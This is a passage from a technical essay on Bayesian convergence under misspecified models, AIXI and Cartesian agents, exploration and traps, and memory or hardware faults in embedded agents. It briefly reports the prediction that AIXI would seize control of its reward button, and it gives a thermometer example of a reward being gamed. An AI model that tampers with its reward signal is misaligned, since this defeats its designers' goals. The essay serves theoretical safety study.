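$$-\ln \xi(x)\ \le\ -\ln\nu(x)+\ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

The agent's total log loss therefore never exceeds that of any hypothesis $\nu$ on its list by more than $\ln(1/w(\nu))$, whatever process produced the data.

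Suppose 5,050 of the 10,000 tosses of the fair coin land heads. The 2/3 hypothesis, the best on the agent's list, has a total log loss of about 7,485.7. The agent's loss is about 7,486.4, which is higher by $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Someone who knew that the coin was fair would have had a loss of about 6,931.5, roughly 555 less than the agent's.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of the posteriors as the agent's trust in them. The bound guarantees that the agent will do nearly as well as its best expert, but even that expert may be bad. The bound also covers only log loss, so an agent can satisfy it and still do much worse than its best expert by another measure.

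### The nearest hypothesis

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution $g$, and hypothesis $\theta$ gives each observation the distribution $p_\theta$. The logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses is then a sum of independent terms, one for each observation. By the law of large numbers,

$$\frac1n\ln\frac{w(\theta\mid x_{1:n})}{w(\theta'\mid x_{1:n})}\ \longrightarrow\ D(g\,\|\,p_{\theta'})-D(g\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

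where $D$ is relative entropy. If $\theta$ is nearer to the truth in this sense, the odds in its favour grow exponentially. This is why the agent with coins of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 settles on 0.7 when the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Each toss multiplies the odds of 0.7 against the fair coin by a typical factor of 1.29.

Berk (1966) proved the general theorem in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the set of hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which he called the asymptotic carrier. If this set has more than one member, the posterior need not converge. The coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3 form such a set, because each has a relative entropy of about 0.059 from the fair coin.

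*Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates on a single point even though the model is wrong. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theorem to hypotheses with infinitely many parameters and shows how fast the posterior concentrates.

The hypothesis nearest to the truth in relative entropy may not be the one the agent would want. As Jewson explains, log loss grows without limit as the probability a hypothesis assigns to an observation approaches zero, so a few outliers can have a large influence. Suppose 99% of readings lie near 0 and a recording fault turns the other 1% into 1,000. An agent that assumes a bell curve of fixed width around an unknown centre will become certain that the centre is 10, where there are no readings.

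A different measure of closeness would give a different answer, and more data wouldn't reconcile the two. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) makes a similar point about economics. When a model is wrong, two estimation methods can measure different quantities, whereas under a correct model they would differ only in how precisely they estimate the same one.

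### Data that depend on the past

Berk's theorem assumes independent observations. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extends it to data with complicated dependence. He replaces the relative entropy of a single observation with a long-run rate,

$$h(\theta)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\,\mathbb E\ln\frac{p(x_{1:t})}{f_\theta(x_{1:t})},$$

where $p$ gives the true probabilities and $f_\theta$ the hypothesis's. His main assumption is that, for each hypothesis, the logarithm of this ratio per observation almost surely approaches $h(\theta)$ under the true process. With some further conditions, a set of hypotheses loses all its posterior probability if the lowest rate in it is higher than the lowest rate overall.

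The further conditions limit the prior weight of hypotheses that look good for too long. For example, one hypothesis might be that the record so far will repeat forever. It fits the past perfectly and soon fails, but by then a similar hypothesis based on a longer record fits perfectly. If such hypotheses have too much prior weight, they can dominate the posterior at every stage. Whether the conditions hold depends on both the prior and the true process, so an agent can't check them from its prior alone.

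Shalizi illustrates the theorem with the "even process", which produces 1s and 0s such that every complete block of 1s has even length. The agent's hypotheses are Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last $k$ symbols. They cover every finite $k$ but include only chains that always give both symbols a positive probability. None of them is true, because when the last $k$ symbols are all 1s, they don't determine whether the number of 1s in the block so far is odd or even. But chains with larger $k$ come arbitrarily close to the even process, so the lowest rate is zero even though no hypothesis attains it.

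The posterior never settles and keeps moving to chains with longer memories. The agent's average extra log loss per symbol still goes to zero, and Shalizi concludes that its forecasts approach the true ones. It's safest to read this as convergence on average, because an unusually long run of 1s can still be longer than the memory of the chains the agent favours at the time. The agent is also always wrong about the sequence 010, which can't occur but has a positive probability under every hypothesis. Shalizi notes that some non-Bayesian methods get this right.

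### When averaging wrong hypotheses misleads

Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments show that an agent can do badly for a long time even if the hypothesis nearest the truth is the one it should want. The task was to predict an output from up to 50 inputs. In the first version, the output was one tenth of the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise with a variance of 1/40. The agent considered linear formulas that used the first $p$ inputs, for every $p$ from 0 to 50, and assumed the noise had the same variance at every data point.

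In the second version, a fair coin decided whether each data point would be "easy", with every input and the output exactly zero. The other points had a noise variance of 1/20, so the average was still 1/40. The uneven noise made every hypothesis false, but the correct formula was still on the list, and it was both the nearest in relative entropy and the best by squared error.

Over 30 runs, the agent on average did very well in the first version and badly in the second. In the second, its average squared error over roughly the first hundred points was about three times that of the correct formula. It favoured formulas with many useless inputs and expected its predictions to be more accurate than they were. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data when there were 100 possible inputs. The results suggest that with infinitely many inputs it would never recover, though the experiments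 can't prove this. Grünwald and John Langford had proved in 2007 that such a permanent failure can happen in a more artificial problem.

The easy points lie exactly where the correct formula predicts, but they do little to help the agent find it, because formulas with different coefficients nearly agree when all the inputs are zero. They disagree elsewhere, so averaging them gives a forecast that is precise at the easy points and vague at the others, which fits the uneven noise better than any single formula does. The mixture therefore has a good log loss, as the regret bound guarantees, and can even beat the nearest hypothesis. But its squared error suffers because the individual formulas in it are poor.

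To remedy this, Grünwald and van Ommen raise the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power $\eta$ below one before applying Bayes' rule, so that the agent learns more slowly. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ from the data. It did almost as well as ordinary conditioning in the first version and far better in the second. Choosing $\eta$ by standard Bayesian methods didn't work.

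They describe the test as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. The remedy also wouldn't help with the fair coin, because any fixed $\eta$ above zero makes the steps of the random walk smaller, but the agent still swings between near-certainties forever.

### What else the agent can get wrong

Demski and Garrabrant list several problems that can arise without realizability. The agent's beliefs may never settle, as with the fair coin, and its probabilities may be uncalibrated. It may also be wrong about averages, hidden quantities and causal structure.

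The fair coin also shows how calibration fails. The agent forecasts heads with probability near 2/3 on infinitely many tosses, but only half of those land heads. A bettor who took the other side would gain about 1/6 of the stake per toss on average.

An agent whose beliefs do settle can have the same problem. Suppose it assumes that measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. Its 95% intervals for the measured quantity are half as wide as they should be, so they contain the true value only about 67% of the time, however many measurements it takes. Raising the likelihood to the power $\eta=1/4$ would correct the intervals here, but Jewson notes that a single power generally can't correct the intervals for several parameters at once.

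Estimates of averages can go wrong because relative entropy gives little weight to rare events, even when the stakes are enormous. Suppose a slot machine pays 0 or 1 with equal chances, except that one play in a million pays a million. The average payout is about 1.5. Hypothesis A has the correct odds for the small payouts but puts the jackpot at one play in ten thousand. Hypothesis B has the correct odds for the jackpot but puts the share of 1s among the small payouts at 55%. The average is about 100 under A and 1.55 under B. Yet A is closer to the truth in relative entropy, and after 10,000 plays the odds will typically favour it over B by more than a trillion to one. With a larger jackpot, the error in the estimated average could be arbitrarily large.

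Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* examines hidden quantities, such as a person's preferences, that an agent infers from behaviour using a wrong model of people. Suppose a diner prefers soup but takes whatever is nearest, which is salad 90% of the time. The agent assumes that people choose the dish they prefer 80% of the time, so it becomes certain that the diner prefers salad. It then gives salad an 80% chance of being the next choice, which is fairly close to the true 90%, but it is wrong about which dish the diner prefers.

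The same can happen with causes. An agent might consider only two possibilities, that a barometer's needle causes storms or that the two are unrelated. The data will favour the first, and the agent will forecast storms well as long as it only watches, but it will wrongly expect that moving the needle would cause a storm.

An error about one part of the data can also damage what the agent learns about another. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy tells Filan about an agent that has a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered bits of a sequence but none about the odd-numbered ones, and so fails to learn the even bits. For example, one hypothesis may be right that 60% of the even bits are 1s but wrongly predict 90% for the odd bits. If only a third of the odd bits are 1s, a rival hypothesis that treats every bit as a fair coin flip will predict the whole sequence better,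 and the agent will come to give each even bit a 50% chance of being 1. This happens because each hypothesis combines a claim about the even bits with one about the odd bits. If the agent's prior treated the two kinds of bits as independent, mistakes about the odd bits would not affect its predictions of the even ones.

When the agent acts, its choices affect what data it sees and therefore which hypothesis is nearest. One action may produce data that favour a second action, which produces data that favour the first. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study such agents in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and note that the agents' actions sometimes fail to converge.

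### Whether a Bayesian should care

*Radical Probabilism* presents the dispute over such failures as a dialogue between an orthodox Bayesian and an imagined Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who argued that beliefs can change rationally without conditioning. The Bayesian responds to the fair coin example, "I assign literally zero probability to the world you describe". If an agent is certain the coin isn't fair, its own beliefs give it no reason to worry about what would happen if the coin were fair.

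This reply is consistent, and it suits someone who is certain that the bias is 1/3 or 2/3. But people often choose a list of hypotheses because it is easy to work with, and they would readily admit that the truth may not be on it. The zero probability they assign to everything off the list is then a side effect of the method and not something they believe.

In the dialogue, Jeffrey answers that the real world is never on the list, because it is too big for any agent to write down in a form it can use for predictions. Ideal agents are limited in this way too. If two of them played rock-paper-scissors and each could predict the other's move perfectly, each would choose the winning move, but they can't both win. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* likewise describes a setting in which being part of the environment constrains an agent whatever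 its capacity.

When no hypothesis is true, a Bayesian can look for the best one instead. In rock-paper-scissors, that might be the hypothesis that the opponent's moves are random. Berk's theorem supports this approach when the data are independent and one hypothesis is nearest to the truth. The agent can then hope to do about as well as its best hypothesis, rather than to learn the truth. Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue that even in Berk's setting, a single agent may benefit from updating in a non-Bayesian way.

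There may also be no best hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. An agent using Laplace's rule will forever alternate between forecasting heads with a probability near 5/6 at the end of each long run of heads and near 1/6 at the end of each long run of tails. The Bayesian can add a hypothesis about this pattern, but a critic can then look for another sequence that defeats the new prior, and Putnam's recipe will always supply one if that prior is computable.

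## The Cartesian agent and the assumptions that separate it from its world

An agent that acts produces part of the record it learns from. The usual way to extend the convergence theorems to such an agent is to place it outside its world and let the two exchange only actions and observations. This makes it much easier for the prior to include the true process. However, an agent can perfectly predict the results of its own behaviour and still behave badly.

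### AIXI

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 by extending Solomonoff's mixture from sequences to environments. At each step $t$ the agent sends out an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $\nu$, here called an environment, gives probabilities for the percepts but not for the actions. The actions come from the agent's policy $\pi$, a rule that takes each history to an action or to a random choice among actions. The probability of a whole history is therefore

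$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\ \prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

The policy's factors are the same under every hypothesis, so they cancel when the agent applies Bayes' rule. An agent that pulls the left lever of a slot machine at random learns from the payout but not from its own choice of lever.

AIXI gives positive weight to every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture $\xi$, counting later rewards for less. With a constant discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy after history $h$ is

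$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots\big],$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

If the true environment $\mu$ has weight $w(\mu)>0$, then for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$

$$\xi^{\pi}(h)\ \ge\ w(\mu)\,\mu^{\pi}(h).$$

This again follows from dominance, and it holds even if no program could carry out $\pi$. The agent's list must include the true environment but need not include the agent itself.

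Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, calls agents that model themselves in this way Cartesian. In the comments on the essay, he explains that a Cartesian reasoner can accept that its thoughts and the physical world both exist, but thinks the thoughts cannot be redescribed in physical terms. His follow-up, *The Problem with AIXI*, is a mock dialogue that draws on arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It rejects Solomonoff induction as a foundation for artificial intelligence because the method is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable. *Embedded Agency* calls the same kind of agent "dualistic" and offers AIXI as the formal model of Alexei, the video-game player.

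### Four assumptions and what each one contributes

The separation between agent and world combines several assumptions, and each supports a different step of the convergence argument.

One assumption is that the channels are fixed and known. Every percept is a symbol from a finite list, and the agent records exactly what the environment sent. Conditioning depends on this because the theorems guarantee success only on records that the true environment produces, so the agent must condition on those same records.

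Another assumption is that no hypothesis has to contain the agent, so the agent may be more powerful than anything it models. This supports the premise that the true environment has positive weight. Putnam's recipe works only if the adversary can run the forecaster. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment on its list, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, so none of these environments can contain an adversary that runs AIXI. A computable agent has the same protection if it has more computing power than the environments on its list.

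The world must also depend on the agent only through its actions. This lets the probability of a history split into a policy part and an environment part, so that one hypothesis can be true whatever policy the agent follows. Suppose a casino could scan the agent's program each night, work out which lever it will pull in the morning, and empty that lever. While the program pulls the left lever, "left pays nothing and right pays 1" correctly describes the machine. But if the agent learns this and switches to the right lever, the casino empties that one. Adding a true hypothesis to the prior could then make it false by changing the agent's policy. An agent that affects its world only through its actions can settle its list of environments before it chooses a policy.

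The last assumption is that nothing interrupts or alters the updating. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist in the sense that nothing in the environment overwrites its policy. The convergence proofs assume that the agent keeps updating forever, always by conditioning its previous posterior on the new percept. If a power surge set the weight of the true environment to zero, conditioning on later percepts could never raise it again.

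Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem requires absolute continuity but none of these assumptions. It applies whether the probabilities describe a video game seen from outside or a world that includes the agent. If an embedded agent's forecasts met the condition, they would merge with the truth just as AIXI's do. A Cartesian agent meets the condition under any policy if the true environment is on its list, because dominance then implies absolute continuity.

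Separating an agent from its environment doesn't guarantee that its hypotheses include the true environment, though. AIXI considers only environments that a program can approximate, and in the discussion of his essay, Bensinger takes seriously the question of what happens if the real world isn't computable. An agent outside such a world would be in the same position as the statisticians with misspecified models.

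### Actions the agent never tries

Merging gives a Cartesian agent accurate beliefs about the policy it actually follows. The values of one policy in two environments differ by at most the largest disagreement between the environments about what will happen under that policy. So if $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, then with probability one under $\mu^{\pi}$

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\ \longrightarrow\ 0.$$

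The agent learns how much reward to expect. But the same $\pi$ appears in both terms and in the probability measure, so the result does not cover other policies the agent could have followed.

Consider a machine with two levers. The agent knows that the left lever always pays 0.6. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the right lever always pays 1 and a 90% chance that it always pays 0. One pull would settle the matter. If the chance of a good right lever is $p$, trying it once and then keeping to the better lever has a value of

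$$p+(1-p)\,0.6\,\gamma,$$

and never trying it has a value of 0.6. With $\gamma=0.9$, the experiment is worthwhile only if $p$ is above about 0.13. An agent with $p=0.1$ therefore pulls the left lever forever. It predicts every payout correctly, and its probability for a good right lever stays at exactly 0.1. If the right lever does pay 1, the agent misses 0.4 on every pull.

This agent reasons correctly, because by its own beliefs the information isn't worth the likely loss. A more patient agent, with $\gamma=0.99$, would try the right lever whenever $p$ was above about 0.015, and would then know the truth about both levers. But for any fixed discount factor below one, some probabilities are too low to justify the experiment.

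### A prior that keeps the agent from learning

With a suitable prior, an agent may never try anything new at all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start from any mixture $\xi$ of the kind AIXI uses and any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. They define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, the reward is 0 from then on, which they call going to hell. Their "dogmatic prior" combines the two. Scaled so that the weights sum to one, it is

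$$\xi'=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\nu+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent starts out 99% sure that deviating from $\pi$ leads to hell. As long as it follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture give every percept the same probability, so the evidence never changes this belief. Deviating has a value of 0 if the threat is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most $0.01/1.01$, or about 0.0099. The agent's best choice is therefore to follow $\pi$ if it expects $\pi$ to have a value above 0.01, and it deviates only when that expected value is close to zero.

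The dogmatic prior still gives positive weight to every environment that the original did. Each keeps at least $0.01/1.01$ of its former weight, so the limit on the agent's total extra log loss rises by only $\ln 101$, or about 4.6. As a basis for prediction, the new prior is nearly as good as the old one. As a basis for action it can be terrible. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it guesses correctly, and $\pi$ guesses only every third bit correctly. The dogmatic agent will do the same, and score worse than someone who guesses at random. If the sequence is computable, the agent will even come to foresee which of its guesses will earn nothing, and still make them. (An agent that cares only about the next reward would escape, because it has nothing to lose on the steps where $\pi$ guesses wrong.)

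Leike and Hutter consider this prior unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of a natural prior that would exclude it. One proposal is to allow only universal machines that a short program can translate into a chosen reference machine and back. This would not exclude the prior, because both translations can be short. One only has to specify $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which takes few bits if the policy is something like "do nothing", and the other takes about seven bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The construction also works when the mixture $\xi$ is not among the hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts it to lists without the mixture by giving each environment a twin that punishes deviation, and giving the twin much more weight. An agent can also stop learning without an unnatural prior, as the agent with the two levers did.

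Leike and Hutter also show that two earlier arguments for AIXI's optimality are weaker than they seemed. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but every policy has this property. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival from the point where the two diverge. AIXI also has the highest expected reward across all environments when they are weighted by its own prior, but an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when judged by a different prior.

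### Traps

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. One measure of success is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's value in the true environment to approach the best achievable value:

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\ \longrightarrow\ 0,$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the value of the best policy from that point on. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI doesn't achieve this in every computable environment. Other agents do achieve versions of it, but it is a weaker guarantee than it appears, because some mistakes are permanent.

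Suppose the agent must choose between two doors and can't leave the room it enters. Every later reward is 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other, which is a trap. If the agent considers both arrangements equally probable, it has an even chance of choosing the trap, and no method of learning could improve on that. Once inside the trap, it knows which door was which, and its forecasts are perfect for every action. It is also asymptotically optimal, since 0 is now the best achievable value.

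In a comment on Bensinger's essay, V_V argues that learning in a world with irreversible actions is a different problem from reasoning about actions that modify the agent. The two-door example supports this, because the agent loses everything even though it is perfectly Cartesian and nothing in the environment affects its reasoning. V_V doubts that the problem has a general solution without supervision or some prior knowledge of the particular environment.

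Leike and Hutter mention one class of environments where an ordinary Bayesian agent becomes asymptotically optimal. In these, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, and it looks further and further ahead as time passes. No mistake is permanent, and gaining information eventually becomes worth almost any fixed loss of reward.

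### Exploring by sampling

An agent can also explore more than its own beliefs would justify. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments whose effects are uncertain. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the rewards it cares about, and then draws again.

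With the two levers, such an agent draws "the right lever pays 1" with probability 0.1 each time until it has tried that lever. The chance that it hasn't tried it after 50 draws is about 0.5%. Under the dogmatic prior, the agent draws something other than the threat of hell about once in a hundred times, so it eventually finds out whether the threat is real, and ends up in hell if it is.

The theorem applies to any countable class of environments that all have positive prior weight. For every environment $\mu$ in the class, the expected gap between $V^*_\mu$ and the sampler's value goes to zero. The environments can be random, can hide information from the agent and need not return to earlier states. There must be finitely many possible actions and percepts, and the discounted rewards must have a finite sum.

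The proof uses merging. With high probability, the environment $\rho$ that the agent draws agrees closely with the true environment about what will follow from the sampler's own behaviour. That behaviour includes, with some probability, the best policy for each environment that still has appreciable weight, because the agent might draw any of them. So $\rho$ and $\mu$ must also agree about what would follow from each other's best policies. Writing $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_\rho$ for those policies,

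$$V^{\pi_\mu}_{\mu}\ \approx\ V^{\pi_\mu}_{\rho}\ \le\ V^{\pi_\rho}_{\rho}\ \approx\ V^{\pi_\rho}_{\mu}.$$

The left end is the highest value any policy could achieve in the true environment, and the right end is the value the agent's policy achieves there. The argument fails for AIXI because AIXI's behaviour need not include the best policy for the true environment, so merging guarantees nothing about that policy.

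The guarantee allows the sampler to keep making mistakes as long as they become rare. Leike and colleagues describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of one half and a path that leads to higher rewards if it opens. The sampler's hypotheses are that the path never opens and, for every step $k$, that it opens after step $k$. If the path never opens, the sampler can't rule out that it will open later, so it almost surely goes back to check infinitely often. With $\gamma=0.9$, each check reduces value by at least 0.045. The gap in value therefore shrinks to zero on average, but not along the sampler's actual history.

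Exploration can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.999, one of a thousand others gives 1 and the rest give 0. An agent that maximises expected reward with $\gamma=0.99$ always pulls the first lever, and over a thousand pulls it gets a total of 1 less than an agent that knows the best lever. The sampler tries the others one by one and gets about 500 less.

Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best informed policy. Leike and colleagues prove that the sampler's average regret per step goes to zero if the environment is "recoverable". In a recoverable environment, if an agent behaves as badly as possible until step $t$ and then switches to the best policy, the value it loses from then on, compared with following the best policy from the start, shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Their theorem also requires discount weights that are positive and never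 increase over time, and a planning horizon that grows more slowly than time.

Recoverability excludes the two doors and, if the discount factor is constant, many milder environments too. With a constant discount factor the agent's horizon stays the same length, so a detour that takes ten steps to correct loses as much value late in the agent's life as early on. The condition is much easier to meet if the horizon grows, for example in proportion to $\sqrt t$. Without recoverability, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain a large reward.

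An agent that explores successfully may still have incorrect beliefs about some actions. The sampler tries only policies that would be best in some environment it still considers possible. Another agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, has phases in which it seeks as much information as it can, so it learns to predict the results of policies it doesn't follow. Leike and Hutter object that it must then take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

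### An agent that predicts its own rewards

All these agents learn how their environment works and plan with that knowledge. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent, AIQI, that has no model of its environment. It has hypotheses only about the total discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes a given action now and then continues as usual. It mixes these hypotheses by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

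The reward total for an action isn't known until $H$ steps later, so AIQI adds completed totals to its record only at regular intervals and runs a separate mixture for each possible offset. It rounds each total down to a multiple of $1/M$ before recording it.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin $\varepsilon>0$, these settings can be chosen so that AIQI's value almost surely comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value and eventually stays there. For a margin of 0.1 with $\gamma=0.9$, the following settings meet their conditions: a random action once in a thousand steps, totals over 66 steps in units of 0.001, and intervals of 104 steps. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee a margin below one quarter in every computable environment.

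The proof applies Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to the predicted totals. Merging makes them accurate along the agent's own path, and the random actions extend this accuracy to nearby paths. With $k$ possible actions, any sequence of $m$ actions has probability at least $(\tau/k)^m$, so a prediction that was badly wrong about such a sequence would also be noticeably wrong about the agent's actual behaviour.

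AIQI never stops taking random actions, so it is exposed to traps. If one of two actions leads to a trap, the settings above give the agent a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of taking it by accident, so it almost surely ends up in the trap eventually. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the agent only with what is still achievable.

AIQI can also fail when it learns from data that another policy produced. It then learns how much reward each action brings if that policy continues afterwards, which may favour the wrong action. AIXI, which models the environment itself, learns to act optimally from such data whenever any policy can.

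The main assumption is that AIQI's mixture contains a grain of truth, which is harder to satisfy here than for AIXI. The reward AIQI will collect depends on its later actions, which depend on its predictions. Its mixture must therefore give weight to the correct predictions for an agent that uses that same mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The environment is as separate from AIQI as it is from AIXI, but AIQI's hypotheses must also account for the agent because they are about its own future rewards.

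## When the world can change the agent's senses, memory or actions

Nothing in a Cartesian agent's world can alter how it learns, though the agent can still lose everything to a trap. In robots, animals and people, however, heat, radiation, drugs and injury can affect the parts that store and revise beliefs. This causes problems even if the agent never tries to predict itself.

### What conditioning takes for granted

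Conditioning works only if the agent receives its evidence correctly, keeps it, and goes on processing it by the same rule. An agent with a faulty sensor can still meet these conditions. Suppose a camera watches a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and misreports one toss in ten at random. It reports heads with probability $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$. The error happens before the report reaches the agent, so it is part of the environment, and the agent can learn to forecast the reports correctly. But it may never learn the coin's bias, because a perfect camera watching a coin that lands heads 66% of the time would produce the same reports.

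Rewards have the same problem. If a robot's reward depends on a thermometer in a greenhouse, holding a lamp to the thermometer earns the same reward as heating the greenhouse. *The Problem with AIXI* predicts that AIXI would eventually seize control of its reward button. AIXI's forecasts could all be correct, because they are about the rewards it receives, not what its designers wanted.

Errors inside the agent are worse. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that a coin has two heads and 0.1 that it is fair. After 20 heads, the odds that the coin has two heads are over nine million to one. Then an electrical fault makes the agent record the next head as a tail. A two-headed coin can't land tails, so the agent becomes certain that the coin is fair, and no number of further heads will change its mind. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, warns that agents who revise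 their beliefs only by ordinary conditioning risk such permanent certainties.

If the agent had expected one record in a thousand to be wrong, the false tail would have left the odds at about 18,500 to one in favour of the coin having two heads. But its hypotheses would then have been about its own memory as well as the coin.

Damage to the updating rule can be even worse. If a fault made the agent halve those odds after each head instead of doubling them, more data would make it increasingly wrong. It couldn't use later evidence to correct the fault, because it would process that evidence with the faulty rule too.

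### The road to Shangri-La

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius argued in 2003 that the mere possibility of memory loss can break the link between an agent's past and present beliefs. In his example, a fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La through the mountains (heads) or by sea (tails). The guardians at the gate leave mountain travellers alone, but they give anyone who came by sea false memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and while the traveller is in the mountains, she is certain that it did. When she walks through the gate, her memories are left unchanged.

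Arntzenius held that she should now give heads a probability of 1/2, because she would have the same memories whichever way the coin had landed. She hasn't forgotten anything or made a mistake, yet her probability falls from 1 to 1/2. Conditioning her previous beliefs on new evidence cannot produce this change. This is a serious problem for conditioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as one of two core norms of Bayesian epistemology.

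One reply is that the traveller should condition her original prior on her current evidence. The essay *person moments make sense of anthropics* treats a person's past beliefs as just another source of information, whose reliability depends on the circumstances. Before the toss, the traveller expected to have mountain memories inside the gate whether the coin landed heads or tails, so conditioning on them leaves the probability of heads at one half.

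This makes conditioning work again, but the proof of Lévy's theorem still doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent's record only grows. Suppose the agent with equal priors on the three coins remembers only the last ten tosses. If the true bias is 0.7, its probability for that coin is 0.68 whenever those tosses include exactly seven heads, and 0.02 whenever they include exactly seven tails. Both will almost surely happen infinitely often, so its probability for that coin will almost surely never converge.

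Others think the traveller should stay certain that she came by the mountains. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz supposes that she can choose, while still on the mountain road, how her beliefs will change at the gate. She knows which road she is on, so the most accurate plan is to keep believing that she came that way. His earlier post, *What if I went by the Sea?*, says that what a sea traveller should believe depends on exactly what the guardians replace.

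Schwarz also considers a robot that loses all memory of its route at the gate. Its designers must choose one rule for both roads before the coin toss. If the robot always becomes certain of the mountains, its expected squared error is 0.5, because it is completely wrong half the time. Giving each road a probability of one half lowers the expected error to 0.25. Schwarz suggests that an ideal agent would keep its knowledge of the route, while a merely rational one would lose it. For a physical agent, the designers' answer of one half seems the relevant one, because they cannot build a rule that depends on erased information.

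### Hypotheses about one's own hardware

The agent that allowed for recording errors needed a hypothesis about its own memory. Bensinger argues that Solomonoff induction is unsuitable for physical agents because it has no proper place for such hypotheses. AIXI can be uncertain about the environment program, but not about the fixed rule that equates the program's output with what AIXI perceives.

Bensinger wants the agent to learn the rule as well, using "bridge hypotheses" that link physical states to experiences. For example, a robot with two cameras might have a physical hypothesis that describes the whole laboratory, including the robot's circuits, without implying what the robot will see. One bridge hypothesis could be that the robot sees whatever is in the left camera's circuit, and another that it sees whatever is in the right camera's. If a technician covers the left camera and the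 robot's view goes dark, the first bridge hypothesis becomes more probable. Either would also imply that the robot will see nothing if someone crushes the relevant circuit. The robot could therefore predict the effects of damage from the same physics it uses for everything else.

Bridge hypotheses would also let the agent learn from what happens to others. Someone who has never taken a hallucinogen can watch how it affects other people and expect it to affect them similarly, because their brain is like other people's. AIXI could learn to predict how drugged people behave, but it has no hypothesis in which a drug would change its own reasoning.

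Bensinger admits that his proposal is informal and that nobody has shown it would improve predictions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy discusses in the interview with Filan, is one attempt at a formal theory. In Bensinger's dialogue, an imaginary defender of AIXI suggests several ways a Cartesian agent could learn about its hardware from experience.

| Suggestion | What the agent would learn | Bensinger's objection |
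|---|---|---|
| Let it observe its own circuits | How its body and its computations are related | It still assumes that its future actions will follow from intact memories |
| Punish it slightly as it approaches a danger | To avoid cliffs and volcanoes | It learns to predict its trainers, who may overlook a danger or be absent |
| Tamper with its hardware in harmless ways | Which changes slow an arm or blur its vision | It learns little from tampering that also makes it forget the tampering |
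| Add a symbol for death that nothing else can follow | That its percepts can end | Its past experience gives it no reason to expect the symbol |

These suggestions seem reasonable when the damage is gradual and the agent remembers it. If a magnet near a certain fuse has slowed the robot's arm a hundred times, a Cartesian agent can predict that the magnet will slow it again. A commenter on the essay points out that young children would kill themselves by accident if their parents didn't watch them, so the need for supervision isn't unique to AIXI. The objections are stronger for damage that affects the agent's memory, or that the agent can experience only once.

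### The anvil problem

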